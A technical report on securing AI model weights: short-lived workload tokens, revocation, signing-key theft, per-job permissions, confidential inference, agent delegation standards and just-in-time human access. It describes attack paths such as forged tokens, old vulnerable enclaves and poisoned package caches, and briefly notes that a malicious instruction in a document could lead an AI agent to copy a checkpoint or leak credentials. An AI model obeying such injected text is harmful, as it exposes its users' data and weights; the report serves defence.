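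OpenAI's exchange has no field for an actor, and its tokens work as service-account credentials. If ten researchers share the labelling pipeline, the token doesn't show which of them started a job, so the developer has to record that separately.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

The access token in the OpenAI example is a bearer token, like a SPIFFE JWT, so anyone with a copy can use it. A key-bound token, such as SPIFFE's WIT-SVID, works only for a sender that holds the matching private key, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without that key.

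The first token in an exchange needs protection too. Jones and colleagues warn that if the issuer doesn't separately authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. OpenAI's JWT exchange doesn't require this authentication, so anyone who copies a SPIFFE token can exchange it until it expires.

OpenAI also lets workloads present an X.509 certificate instead of a JWT, though it doesn't accept SPIFFE's own X.509 documents. The workload must then send both the access token and an accepted certificate with its API requests. This blocks an outsider who has only the token. But OpenAI doesn't bind the token to the certificate, so a stolen token could work with a different certificate that OpenAI accepts from the same company.

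AWS credentials offer some of the protection of a bound token. The job signs each request with a secret key that it never sends, so intercepting a request doesn't reveal the key. But someone who copies the full set of credentials from the job's memory can still use them elsewhere.

When key binding isn't available, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend compensating with shorter lifetimes, narrower audiences and network restrictions. Kubernetes can help with network restrictions because its *bound service account token improvements* put the name of the pod's machine in the signed token, so a recipient that knows which machine is calling can detect a copy sent from another one.

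None of this stops an attacker who is running code inside the job, because they can use its private key without copying it.

### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a company replaces a stored key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment. The key will work for another 45 days on average. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment will work for another 30 minutes on average, a reduction by a factor of 2,160. These figures assume that nobody notices the theft and that the thief cannot get another token.

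A stolen token stays usable a little longer if the job renews early. A job that replaces its one-hour token every 30 minutes always has a token with 30 to 60 minutes left, so a stolen one works for another 45 minutes on average.

A thief whose access expires sooner has to copy data faster. Moving one terabyte out of the company over 45 days takes about 2 megabits per second, which could easily go unnoticed. Moving it in 30 minutes takes about 4.4 gigabits per second. Inside the cluster, 30 minutes may be more than enough time to copy it, given that the 1,440-machine job at ByteDance resumed from its checkpoint in just over three minutes.

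A short credential lifetime helps little while an attacker still controls the workload. An attacker who gets code running inside a job on day 10 of a 60-day run can keep requesting new identity tokens from the SPIRE agent and exchanging them for the remaining 50 days. That is longer than the 45 days of access an attacker gets on average from the stored key. OpenAI similarly warns that any process able to fetch a job's SPIFFE token can try to exchange it.

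Short-lived credentials still make it easier to recover from an attack. Once the company removes the attacker from the job, any one-hour tokens they copied stop working within the hour, whereas a copied key works until someone replaces it. The design in Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* also limits each machine's kubelet to requesting tokens for pods on that machine, so an attacker who takes over one machine doesn't get access to the tokens of every job in the cluster.

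### Renewal during a 60-day run

In a hypothetical 60-day run with 1,000 workers, each worker has its own one-hour token and renews it every 30 minutes. Each worker renews 2,880 times, for a total of 2.88 million renewals, or about 0.56 per second. The table compares this illustrative case with two other token lifetimes.

| Token lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Renewals per worker | Total renewals | Average rate | Outage every running worker can survive |
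|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 34,560 | 34.56 million | 6.7 per second | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 2,880 | 2.88 million | 0.56 per second | 30 minutes |
| 12 hours | 9 hours | 240 | 240,000 | One every 22 seconds | 6 hours |

The average load is modest even with five-minute tokens. However, workers that start together will also renew together, sending 1,000 requests at once, unless each waits a slightly different length of time before renewing.

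Issuer outages are a bigger concern. If workers renew their one-hour tokens every 30 minutes, a running worker has between 30 minutes and an hour left when the issuer fails. A replacement worker has no token, so it can't start work until the issuer returns. At the Llama 3 run's rate of about one failure every three hours, there is roughly a 15 percent chance that a machine breaks and needs replacing during a 30-minute outage.

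Renewals can also fail one at a time, and a single failed worker may halt the whole run. If one renewal in a million failed permanently, the run's 2.88 million renewals would include about three such failures on average. Retries reduce this risk. If a worker can make three independent attempts at each renewal, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of any permanent failure during the run falls to about 0.3 percent. During an outage, however, all three attempts will probably fail.

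A job can lose access even when the issuer is working. A program may read its token file only once, at startup. The one-year extension in Kubernetes hides this mistake, but according to Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement*, such programs lose access to the API server when the year ends. A program may also read a half-written file. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho prevent this by having the software write a temporary file and then rename it. Clocks that disagree can also make a valid token look expired.

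A training job doesn't need its storage credential continuously, so if renewal fails between checkpoints, the job can often keep computing while it retries. It needs to pause only if it can't load more data or save its progress. A long-lived backup key would also keep the job running, but it would restore the standing privilege that short-lived tokens were meant to remove.

### Revoking access before expiry

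A recipient can verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting a token after the issuer has revoked it. If a company discovers a theft at 12:05 and revokes the stolen token immediately, the thief may still be able to use it until it expires at 13:00.

The Kubernetes API server stops accepting a pod's token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time, which normally includes a grace period for shutting down. An outside service would have to check every token with Kubernetes to detect the deletion, and it would then stop working whenever the API server was unreachable.

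An administrator can also cut off access at the receiving service. Disabling an OpenAI mapping prevents new exchanges. For tokens already in use, the administrator can try restricting the service account or the list of permitted network addresses, since API requests remain subject to both. OpenAI's exchange doesn't check certificate revocation lists, so a certificate that the company has revoked may continue to work there until it expires, unless an administrator also changes OpenAI's settings.

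Revoking the first token in an exchange doesn't automatically revoke the second. Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation. If a job obtained 12-hour AWS credentials at noon and an administrator deleted its SPIRE entry a minute later, the credentials could remain valid until midnight unless someone also blocked them at AWS. A company should base its estimate of how quickly it can remove access on the longest-lived credential in the chain.

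### The issuer's signing key

A thief who copies the issuer's private signing key can create tokens for any job, with any audience and expiry time. These forged tokens pass the same checks as genuine ones. The thief can skip attestation, and the issuer has no record of the tokens because it didn't make them. The SolarWinds attackers forged tokens, and a 2026 case also involved a stolen signing key.

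Kubernetes has traditionally kept the key that signs service account tokens in a file that the API server loads at startup, where anyone with privileged access to the server can copy it. Kubernetes' *Support external signing of service account tokens* (2019) lets the API server send token contents to a separate signer, such as a hardware security module, which signs data without releasing its key. The feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.36 and adds about a millisecond to each token request, plus the signer's processing time.

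An attacker who can send requests to the signer can still get forged tokens signed, but they can't steal the key and keep signing tokens elsewhere. The design therefore restricts which programs may contact the signer. If the signer fails, the API server can't issue new tokens, and an API server that restarts during the outage will fail to start.

Regularly replacing the signing key limits how long a stolen copy is useful. During a planned replacement, the issuer publishes the old and new public keys together until tokens signed with the old key have expired. With one-hour tokens, the overlap lasts about an hour. With Kubernetes' one-year tokens, the company must keep trusting the old key for up to a year or risk breaking programs that haven't loaded a new token. The Gardener project, which makes software for managing Kubernetes clusters, advises waiting at least 12 hours for a cluster's own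 components to receive new tokens.

After a thief steals the private key, the company has to withdraw the old public key immediately, which also invalidates the tokens of legitimate jobs. Even then, OpenAI could accept a forged token for another ten minutes, because it stores its copy of an issuer's public keys for 600 seconds. The access token it returns is valid for an hour, so the thief could have access for up to 70 minutes after the withdrawal unless someone also blocks the account.

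An attacker who can change the issuer's list of public keys may not need the private key, because they can add a key of their own. Google Cloud recommends protecting the web address where the issuer publishes this list. OpenAI also lets an administrator upload the list directly, which avoids relying on that address. However, exchanges will fail if the administrator doesn't update the list before the issuer starts using a new key.

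Separate trust domains limit the damage from any one theft. Narrow mappings do too, because a forged name is useful only if some service accepts it.

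## What jobs, servers and AI agents may touch

An identity gives a job no access until some service has a rule that covers it. In a weight store, a rule states who may do what to which object. For the servers that run a model called m7, it could look like this, with the hash shortened:

```
allow
  identity : spiffe://serve.example.org/role/inference/model/m7/*
  action   : read
  object   : weights/released/m7/sha256:9c41...
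```

The store refuses any request that no rule allows. This rule applies to a role, so the company writes it once for all of m7's servers. The servers are in a separate trust domain from the training cluster.

### Permissions at each stage

The table below applies such rules to five kinds of job at a hypothetical AI developer. "Released weights" are versions the company has approved for use, and "secrets" covers both credentials and decryption keys. Where a job may write, it can add new files but can't change or delete existing ones.

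| Job | Raw data | Checkpoints | Released weights | Logs | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Read; write cleaned copies elsewhere | No access | No access | Write only | Its own credentials for outside services |
| Training | No access; reads one cleaned dataset | Read and write in its own folder | No access | Write only | Keys for its dataset and folder |
| Evaluation | No access; reads its test questions | Read the one under test | Read the one under test | Write only | Key for the model under test |
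| Fine-tuning | No access; reads one approved dataset | Read one base model; write in its own folder | Read one, if it is the starting point | Write only | Keys for its dataset, starting model and folder |
| Inference | No access | No access | Read one approved version | Write only | Key for that version |

Data preparation jobs get no access to model weights because they open files from the public internet, and a malicious file might exploit a bug in the program that opens it. An attacker who got in that way would find text but no models. If a job needs a model to label documents, it can call one through an API.

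The training job can't read raw data because that would let it train on data that hasn't been cleaned. It can't write to the cleaned dataset either, since a compromised job could then change what every later model learns. It also can't access the test questions, because a model trained on the answers may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

Denying a training job permission to delete checkpoints protects its earlier ones from its own faults, but the store then fills up. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so hourly checkpoints over a 54-day run would take up about 1,050 terabytes. A separate clean-up job can have permission to delete checkpoints without permission to read them, so an attacker who took it over could destroy checkpoints but couldn't steal them.

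An evaluation job that could write to checkpoints might alter the model it is supposed to measure. A fine-tuning job isn't allowed to change its base model, because other teams start from the same files, or to read other teams' fine-tuned models, which may include versions without safeguards. The model it produces needs as much protection as the base model, because it is usually a slightly altered copy.

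None of the five jobs can write released weights. A separate release job copies a checkpoint to the released-weights storage after the company approves it. RAND recommends keeping a central inventory of production models and checking their weights against hashes or signatures. The release job could record each approved checkpoint's hash in that inventory, and a server could reject a file that doesn't match.

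An inference server can load m7 but can't list the weight store. It already has the address of the file it needs, so a list would mainly help an attacker, who could learn the names, sizes and dates of unreleased models. Blocking the list does little unless the server's read access is also limited, because an attacker who could read the whole store might guess that m8 exists and request it.

Jobs can write logs but not read them, because logs may contain customers' prompts or credentials that another program recorded by mistake. Jobs also can't delete log entries, so an attacker inside a job can't erase earlier evidence. No job can browse the secret store, because that would give it every other job's access.

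### Releasing a key only to an attested workload

These rules apply only to requests that go through the store. Someone who administers the storage system, or steals its disks, can get around them. Encrypting the weights helps if the key is kept elsewhere and goes only to the right program.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to do this for inference. The design relies on the isolated environments of confidential computing.

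1. Before deployment, the company encrypts the weights with a data key. A key service encrypts the data key with a master key of its own. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can then go into ordinary storage.
2. The inference program starts in an isolated environment and copies in the encrypted weights.
3. The program creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the program's hash and the temporary public key.
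4. The program sends this document and the encrypted data key to the key service.
5. The key service verifies the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved programs. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program uses its temporary private key to recover the data key, and then decrypts the weights.

The signed document has to include the temporary public key. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the connection could forward a genuine document with their own public key and receive a data key they could decrypt.

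Unlike SPIRE, attested key release is meant to work even when an attacker has root access to the host. The attacker can stop the server or copy the encrypted files, but can get the data key only by running an approved program in genuine isolation or by exploiting a flaw in the hardware or the program.

The protection also depends on who controls the key service. The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own service, in the company's cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's login to that account, finds the encrypted weights, edits the key's access policy and decrypts them. The attacker doesn't need to defeat attestation, because the edited policy no longer requires it. Anyone who can edit that policy therefore effectively has standing access to the weights, and a company should count them among the people who can read a model.

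A company can instead run a key service on its own machine, which keeps cloud administrators away from the policy. It must then build the service securely and write code that validates attestation documents correctly. The strictest option is to create the key inside the isolated environment and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. This option is hard to build on some current systems, where the isolated environment has no permanent storage and loses the key at shutdown.

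The list of approved programs needs regular pruning. If a company approves a new server image every two weeks and never removes old ones, the list grows by 26 images a year. An attacker who controls a host can start an old image with a known flaw, receive the key because the image is still approved, and then exploit the flaw to get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is an isolated environment for running programs). They also warn against releasing keys to programs in debug mode, where an attacker can inspect the memory.

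One proposal for especially risky models is to keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This is a form of just-in-time access for software. It works better for a model that loads once a week than for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

### What companies have deployed since 2024

These designs need support from the GPU as well as the main processor, because the GPU does most of the computation. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for this support as the first of six security measures. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine and unmodified, and weights that could be encrypted for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs and stay encrypted until they were loaded on the GPU. At the time, early versions of confidential computing for GPUs were just reaching the market, and OpenAI said success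 was "far from given".

The first two parts are now in commercial products. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in AI clusters, runs a service that checks signed evidence from the GPU and the main processor against known-good values. A virtual machine that passes this check can receive the model's decryption key. NVIDIA also supports Confidential Containers, which run each Kubernetes pod in its own isolated virtual machine and keep the model encrypted until attestation succeeds.

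Google Cloud offers Gemini 2.5 Flash on customers' own premises, where customers physically control the machine. The model runs in confidential virtual machines on a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Customers must use a hardware configuration that Google has certified and give Google the machine's identification details, which comes close to OpenAI's idea of tying a model to particular hardware.

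In April 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Google Cloud virtual machines that bring confidential computing to its newer Blackwell GPUs, the first such offering in any cloud. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform extends this protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, which matters for models too large for one machine. The AI developer Cohere sells an encrypted "Model Vault", and Cohere's *Security Model* lists privileged insiders at the cloud provider and at Cohere among the threats it covers.

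Other deployments mainly aim to protect users' privacy. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute. In December 2025, it gave about a 70 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch similar services by mid-2027. Anthropic has said it is researching and building confidential inference, partly to secure model weights.

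The slowdown from confidential computing is less of an obstacle than OpenAI feared. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that software and configuration changes remove most of it, so inference runs almost as fast as it does without confidential computing.

These examples all concern inference, but a pretraining run produces the weights. If that run happens outside an isolated environment, unencrypted copies exist before anyone can encrypt the finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready or training inside isolated environments. Destroying them is difficult for a company that keeps old checkpoints in case training goes wrong.

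### What remains exposed in memory

A GPU has to decrypt the weights to use them, but sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted while they are in the GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as encrypted there. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they are unencrypted there on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and the hardware only controls which programs can read them.

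*CloakLM* is probably right that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, because the GPU reads them every time the model processes input, and decrypting them on every read would be too slow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe unencrypted data in the GPU's private memory. Data is encrypted when it moves between the main processor and the GPU, or over NVIDIA's direct links between GPUs in the same protected group. To read the weights, an attacker would therefore need a flaw in the GPU's access control or a way to physically read its memory chips.

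Cohere says the remaining risks include side-channel attacks, which infer data from signals such as timing, and attacks that require deep physical access. It also lists the risk that outsiders can see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they use.

The approved program can leak the weights too. If a malicious request triggers a bug in it, the attacker's code runs inside the isolated environment, where the weights are already readable. The program should therefore have few features and few permitted network connections.

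According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup. A later break-in won't trigger a new check, and the key service can't take back a key it has already released. Google's on-premises Gemini service requires a regular signal between the customer's machine and Google. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This limits how long a disconnected machine can run the model, but 30 minutes may be enough for an attacker already inside.

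### Services that many jobs share

Jobs also depend on shared services. A package cache stores copies of software libraries so that each machine doesn't have to download them from the internet. An artefact store holds files that one job makes for another, such as datasets and container images. A build pipeline turns source code into those images.

Shared services tend to collect permissions, because each new team adds the access its jobs need and nobody has much reason to remove any. Suppose 40 teams each have a private area in one artefact store. No team's jobs can read another team's area, but the service can read all 40, so an attacker who takes it over can too.

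Write access to a shared package cache can let an attacker get around the table of permissions. An attacker who controls a data-preparation job has no direct access to weights. But if that job can add packages to the cache that training jobs use, the attacker can replace a library with an altered one. The next training job to install that library runs the attacker's code under the training job's identity, with access to its checkpoints. Checking the image hash wouldn't reveal this, because the hash doesn't cover software installed after the image is built.

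The company can prevent this by letting jobs read the cache but not write to it. A separate import job adds packages after checking them, and training jobs request each package by its hash. Maintaining a cache for each of the 40 teams would probably be too much work, but the company can keep experiments and untrusted code on a different cache from the main training runs.

An artefact store should use the caller's permissions instead of broad permissions of its own. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends exchanging the caller's token for a transaction token, which is short-lived and works only for one request with particular details, such as reading one named file. If the store's front end instead forwarded each job's original token to the storage system behind it, an attacker who took over the front end could collect tokens that work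 for other requests too.

Encryption can also reduce what the artefact store can reveal. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* proposes keeping the whole container image, including the model, encrypted until it reaches an attested environment. The store then never needs the key, so an attacker who copies the image from it can't read the contents. The store can still lose or delete the image.

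Build pipelines are harder to contain, because whoever controls one can insert code into every image it produces. Attested key release does not protect against this. If an attacker alters the inference program before the company records its hash, the approved hash will be that of the altered program, and the key service will release the key to it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same file. Two parties can then build the program separately and compare the results, so an attacker would have to compromise both builds in the same way. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging. Both builds could still include the same malicious third-party library, so the company should also remove unnecessary libraries and audit the rest.

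The pipeline that builds an image shouldn't be able to add the image's hash to the key service's list. A separate job can add it after the builds match. The company can also run low-risk and sensitive builds on different machines, so that a researcher's test image and the production inference server never share a build environment.

### Three ways to give an AI agent access

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools until it finishes a task. Employees use agents to write code, search documents and investigate failed training runs. An agent needs access to the systems it works on, but the employee's own access may go far beyond what the task requires.

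Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to find out why a small experiment failed, which requires reading one checkpoint. Ana can read 30 checkpoints, but the company lets coding agents read only checkpoints from small experiments, which include five of her 30.

| Arrangement | Whom the checkpoint store sees | What the agent can read | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials | Ana | All 30 of Ana's checkpoints | End Ana's session too |
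| Separate agent identity | The agent | Every small experiment, including other teams' | Disable the agent, perhaps for everyone |
| Delegated permission | Ana and the agent | The five allowed to both, or just the one Ana approved | Revoke this permission |

Letting the agent borrow Ana's credentials is the easiest option to set up, because the agent can use a session already open on her computer. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) points out that the service then can't distinguish the agent from Ana, a script or someone who has stolen her session.

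A separate identity solves that problem but can create another if many employees share the agent, because it then needs access to all their projects. If 50 employees each have four private folders, the agent can read all 200, and any employee might get it to open a colleague's. A separate identity works better for an agent that runs on a schedule and doesn't act for any particular person.

With delegated permission, the store receives both names and can require both to have access. OpenAI's job posting *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes similar goals for the company's own systems: delegated, time-limited permissions for particular actions, with no credential sharing. The posting is evidence of what OpenAI wants to build, but doesn't show how much of it already works.

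None of these arrangements stops an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A malicious instruction in a document could lead Ana's agent to copy the checkpoint it was supposed to inspect. But delegation limits the agent to at most five of Ana's 30 checkpoints, or to one if she approved only one.

### A new protocol for agents

*AIP*, by Sunil Prakash, argues that existing identity systems don't handle delegation between agents well enough. It cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. None had authentication. MCP supports OAuth but doesn't require it.

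Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol uses a token that agents add signed blocks to as they pass work along. In the paper's example, a person's system signs the first block, which lets an agent use search and email for 30 minutes with a budget of $5. That agent gives part of the task to a specialist agent and adds a second signed block, which allows only search and reduces the budget to $1. The search server verifies both signatures and checks that the second block doesn't grant more than the first. When the specialist finishes, it can add a block describing the result.

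An agent can narrow the permissions without contacting the original issuer. With an ordinary signed JWT, it would need a new token, because changing the old one invalidates the signature.

Prakash tried six attacks on the protocol 100 times each, and it blocked all 600 attempts. Plain JWTs blocked four of the six kinds. They didn't stop an agent from delegating too many times or leaving the reason for a delegation blank, but the rules against both are defined by the new protocol and aren't part of plain JWTs. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence, so the result is closer to six successful tests than to 600.

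The speed tests are more informative. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of a total of 2,749, or less than 0.1 percent. The tests ran on one computer, and the paper leaves a comparison with OAuth 2.1 for later work.

The design has other limitations. Each token sets a spending limit but doesn't track spending, so another system has to add up what the agent has spent. Agents report their own results by default. The first version also has no working system for revoking tokens, so it relies on them expiring in less than an hour.

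Prakash makes three objections to using SPIFFE for agents. SPIRE needs its own servers and signing authorities, certificates take too long to issue for agents that exist only briefly, and a SPIFFE identity doesn't carry over between protocols. An agent that uses a SPIFFE identity to call a tool through MCP has no standard way to present it in A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks.

The cost of servers matters less to an AI developer that already runs SPIRE for its training jobs, and the delay matters only for agents that run very briefly. The objection about protocols is more serious, because SPIFFE was designed to identify workloads and leaves delegation to other systems. Prakash also acknowledges that SPIFFE offers stronger guarantees for static workloads, partly because it can use hardware attestation.

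### Combining existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues, including engineers from OpenAI, AWS and Okta, take the opposite approach and treat an agent as a workload. They combine SPIFFE, OAuth and WIMSE, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) project on workload identity across different systems. Their draft isn't a direct reply to Prakash, who criticised its first version because the authorization section read "TODO Security". The July 2026 version sets out authorization in detail, and the IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft.

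Under this design, Ana's agent has one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE ID, and proves it with a short-lived credential. Ana logs in to an authorization server and approves the access. The agent then receives a token such as this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.org",
  "client_id": "spiffe://agents.example.org/coding/session/8841",
  "aud": "https://checkpoints.example.org",
  "scope": "checkpoint.read",
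  "exp": 1796472900
}
```

The `sub` field identifies Ana, and `client_id` identifies the agent. The checkpoint store must use both to decide whether to allow a request. The scope is broad, so the company would need another rule or a narrower scope to restrict the agent to one checkpoint.

Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, since a malicious document could trick it into revealing them. Even if tokens are kept out of the model's input, an agent that can run commands on a machine where they are stored in a file could read them. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) combines existing mechanisms so that the user's OAuth tokens are never exposed to the agent.

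Under the Kasselman draft, if an agent asks Ana for permission in a chat window, her clicking "yes" is not enough to authorize it. The authorization server has to record her approval and issue the permission, perhaps after sending a request to her phone. Otherwise a compromised agent could claim that she had agreed. The draft notes that existing standards don't fully cover approvals in the middle of a task.

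*AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, which is some evidence that the combination works. Sharma cites a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST that also proposes adapting existing protocols for agents.

When an OAuth token is exchanged, nested `act` fields can record the original chain of authorization, though only for information. Prakash's criticism that the exchange leaves no such record is therefore too strong. The new protocol is stricter than OAuth because a server checks every step in the chain before allowing a request.

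The standards are still changing. The IETF's OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its charter in June 2026, and Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes independent identities for agents. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026) of Anthropic, adapts the Kasselman framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. It requires agent identifiers that the platform never reassigns, so that a new agent can't inherit an old one's access. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), which proposed a way for users to authorize a named agent, expired in February 2026.

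Neither approach specifies how to decide what access a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that neither WIMSE nor SPIFFE limits an agent to a particular task. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) says these standards identify an agent but don't decide whether each action is allowed, and proposes a separate check before every tool call. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover how to translate a request into permissions.

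Someone or something has to translate Ana's request to "find out why the experiment failed" into permission to read one checkpoint and its logs. If the agent decides, a malicious document might lead it to request more access than the task needs, and if Ana decides, she may approve too much to avoid being interrupted again. A company could instead define permissions for common tasks in advance and require a new approval for anything else.

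Checking each action separately can miss the combined effect of many actions. A large model's weights usually occupy many files, and an agent might have a legitimate reason to open any one of them. To stop it from copying them all, the store would have to track every file read during the task, whether by the agent or by any other agents it asked for help.

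## How a person gets raised access for a limited time

Rules for jobs and agents cover work that a company can plan. When something breaks, a person may need access that no rule gives them in advance, and just-in-time elevation is meant for these cases.

Suppose a training run, `run-117`, crashes at night and can't load its newest checkpoint. The scheduler restarts the run from the previous checkpoint, but someone still has to find out whether a failing disk, a software bug or an intruder damaged the file. Ben, an engineer on the storage team, is assigned the task, but he has no access to checkpoints when he starts his shift.

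### One request from start to finish

Ben is eligible for the role `checkpoint-reader`, which means he can ask for it but has none of its permissions yet. Google (2024) uses the same arrangement for the roles that run its production services. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, engineers on the company's online services become eligible by passing a screening, completing training and getting a manager's approval. They repeat the training every year and the screening every two years, and lose their eligibility automatically if they miss or fail either.

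Ben logs in to the access service, the program that handles requests for elevation, and submits this:

```
requester : ben@example.org
role      : checkpoint-reader
object    : checkpoints/run-117/step-48000
duration  : 2 hours
reason    : INC-2291, newest checkpoint fails to load
```

The access service can check part of the reason. It can look up incident 2291 and confirm that it is open, concerns `run-117` and belongs to the storage team. It couldn't check a reason like "debugging" this way. When Google staff need privileged access in Google Cloud, Google's tools evaluate the reason they give, such as a support ticket number, along with their role and the context. A reason that no system checks is mainly a record and a reminder. Cloudflare's *Announcing Access Temporary Authentication* describes an access gateway that first asked users for a reason and later added time limits and a second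 person's approval.

A policy engine then checks the request against the company's rules, which let storage engineers read one checkpoint for up to four hours from a company laptop. If Ben had asked for every checkpoint of the run, or for a week of access, the engine would have refused the request before anyone else saw it. Lockbox, Microsoft's access tool, also rejects requests that go beyond an engineer's eligibility and sends only the rest to a reviewer.

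The request then goes to an approver, someone other than Ben who knows the checkpoint store and can judge whether he needs two hours. If nobody answers, the request should lapse. Microsoft applies this rule when customers have a say over access to their content, so an engineer gets no access if the customer doesn't respond in time.

After approval, an issuer gives Ben a temporary credential for this one checkpoint, valid from 14:00 to 16:00. He confirms his login with a second factor and starts a session. The checkpoint store checks the credential each time he reads part of the file. When the credential expires, the access service must remove anything else it created for him, such as a group membership or a working copy of the checkpoint on a diagnostic machine.

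| Step | What enforces it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The identity system, using personnel records | People who have changed teams can still ask |
| Request | The access service | Nobody gets new access except by the emergency route |
| Reason | The access service and the incident tracker | Any plausible sentence is enough |
| Policy check | The policy engine | A rule that is too broad lets through excessive requests; if the engine is down, requests should fail |
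| Approval | The access service and a colleague | A careless approver admits anything the policy allows |
| Issue | The identity provider, certificate authority or cloud provider | Ben has approval but no access |
| Session | The checkpoint store, server or proxy | Ben can do more than the grant covers |
| Expiry | The system that checks the credential | A slow clock gives Ben extra time |
| Removal | The access service or a clean-up job | Ben keeps his access |

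Ben will complain if the request or issue step fails, because he can't do his work, but he may not notice if removal fails. A company therefore needs a separate check that compares the grants on record with the access people actually have.

Eligibility to request access also needs to be checked. Microsoft's IT department found that it had few checks on whether administrators kept their privileges when they moved within the company. It introduced a quarterly review in which the administrator, their manager and the role's owner must all approve continued access. For its online services, Microsoft also connects personnel records to the identity system, so that people who move or leave lose any access they have and the right to request more.

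### Four ways to grant the access

Temporary group membership is usually the easiest method to add to existing systems. The identity provider, the service through which employees log in, adds Ben to a group, and every system that grants access to the group lets him in. He also gets all of the group's other permissions, even those he doesn't need. Segment, which makes customer-data software, once had a group whose members could log in to servers in all of its AWS accounts, for example.

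Segment later built a service for temporary membership. *Access Service*, by Andy Li, describes how an engineer requests a single role for a set time and how a daily job removes people whose time is up. With a daily job, Ben's two-hour grant could last 26 hours. The delay mattered less at Segment, where the shortest period Li lists is a day.

A short-lived SSH certificate suits work on a particular machine. SSH is the standard tool for opening a command line on a remote server. The company's certificate authority signs Ben's public key with a command like this:

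```
ssh-keygen -s access_ca -I ben-INC-2291 \
  -n checkpoint-reader -V +2h ben.pub
```

The certificate lets Ben log in to the account `checkpoint-reader` for the next two hours. The server needs only the authority's public key to check it, so Ben can log in even if the access service has since gone down. The certificate expires without a clean-up job. But it gives Ben a shell, so he can run any command the account permits. Google warns that someone with a shell on a production service can run arbitrary code, which is hard to audit, and can copy credentials and use them to keep access after leaving.

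If the checkpoint is in cloud storage, Ben can take on a temporary cloud role instead. The provider gives him short-lived credentials, much as it does for a job, and the storage service checks them on every request. AWS lets the access service attach an extra policy to a session, which can narrow a general reading role to one checkpoint. Otherwise, Ben gets everything the general role allows. Li lists custom roles as future work for Segment, with engineers selecting the permissions they need.

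With a proxy, Ben never has the credential. He sends a command to the proxy, which checks it, carries it out and returns the result. Google describes one such tool for administrative commands. When an engineer asks it to stop a job, the proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group and waits for a member of a second group to approve before running the command. The servers refuse administrative commands from anywhere else, except in emergencies.

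A proxy seems the best choice for a damaged checkpoint, because Ben probably doesn't need to see the weights. The proxy could run one command that compares each piece of the file with the hash the training job recorded when it wrote that piece, and reports which ones differ. Another command could count the values that aren't valid numbers. Either would return a page of text, whereas a debugging tool with full access might load 810 gigabytes. If the results don't explain the fault, Ben can ask for a cloud role that covers only the damaged pieces.

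Proxies take work to build and maintain. When a proxy is down, nobody can use the systems behind it in the normal way, so Google runs several copies. An attacker might also take over the proxy, so Google's version carries out each request on behalf of the person who sent it and has no powerful role of its own. A proxy that stores one credential for the whole checkpoint store would be a much more attractive target.

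Google started with widespread SSH access and narrowed it in stages. Teams that used a few predictable commands got tools that do only what those commands did, and teams with less predictable needs got proxies. A few teams working on low-level infrastructure still use a shell, with another person's approval. Microsoft's and Segment's systems keep more of the older approach, in which people get a role and then use their normal tools.

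### Why a session can outlast its grant

Ben's SSH certificate expires at 16:00. If he logs in at 15:55, he can still be working in that session at 19:00, because the server checks the certificate only at login. After 16:00, he can't use the certificate to open another session.

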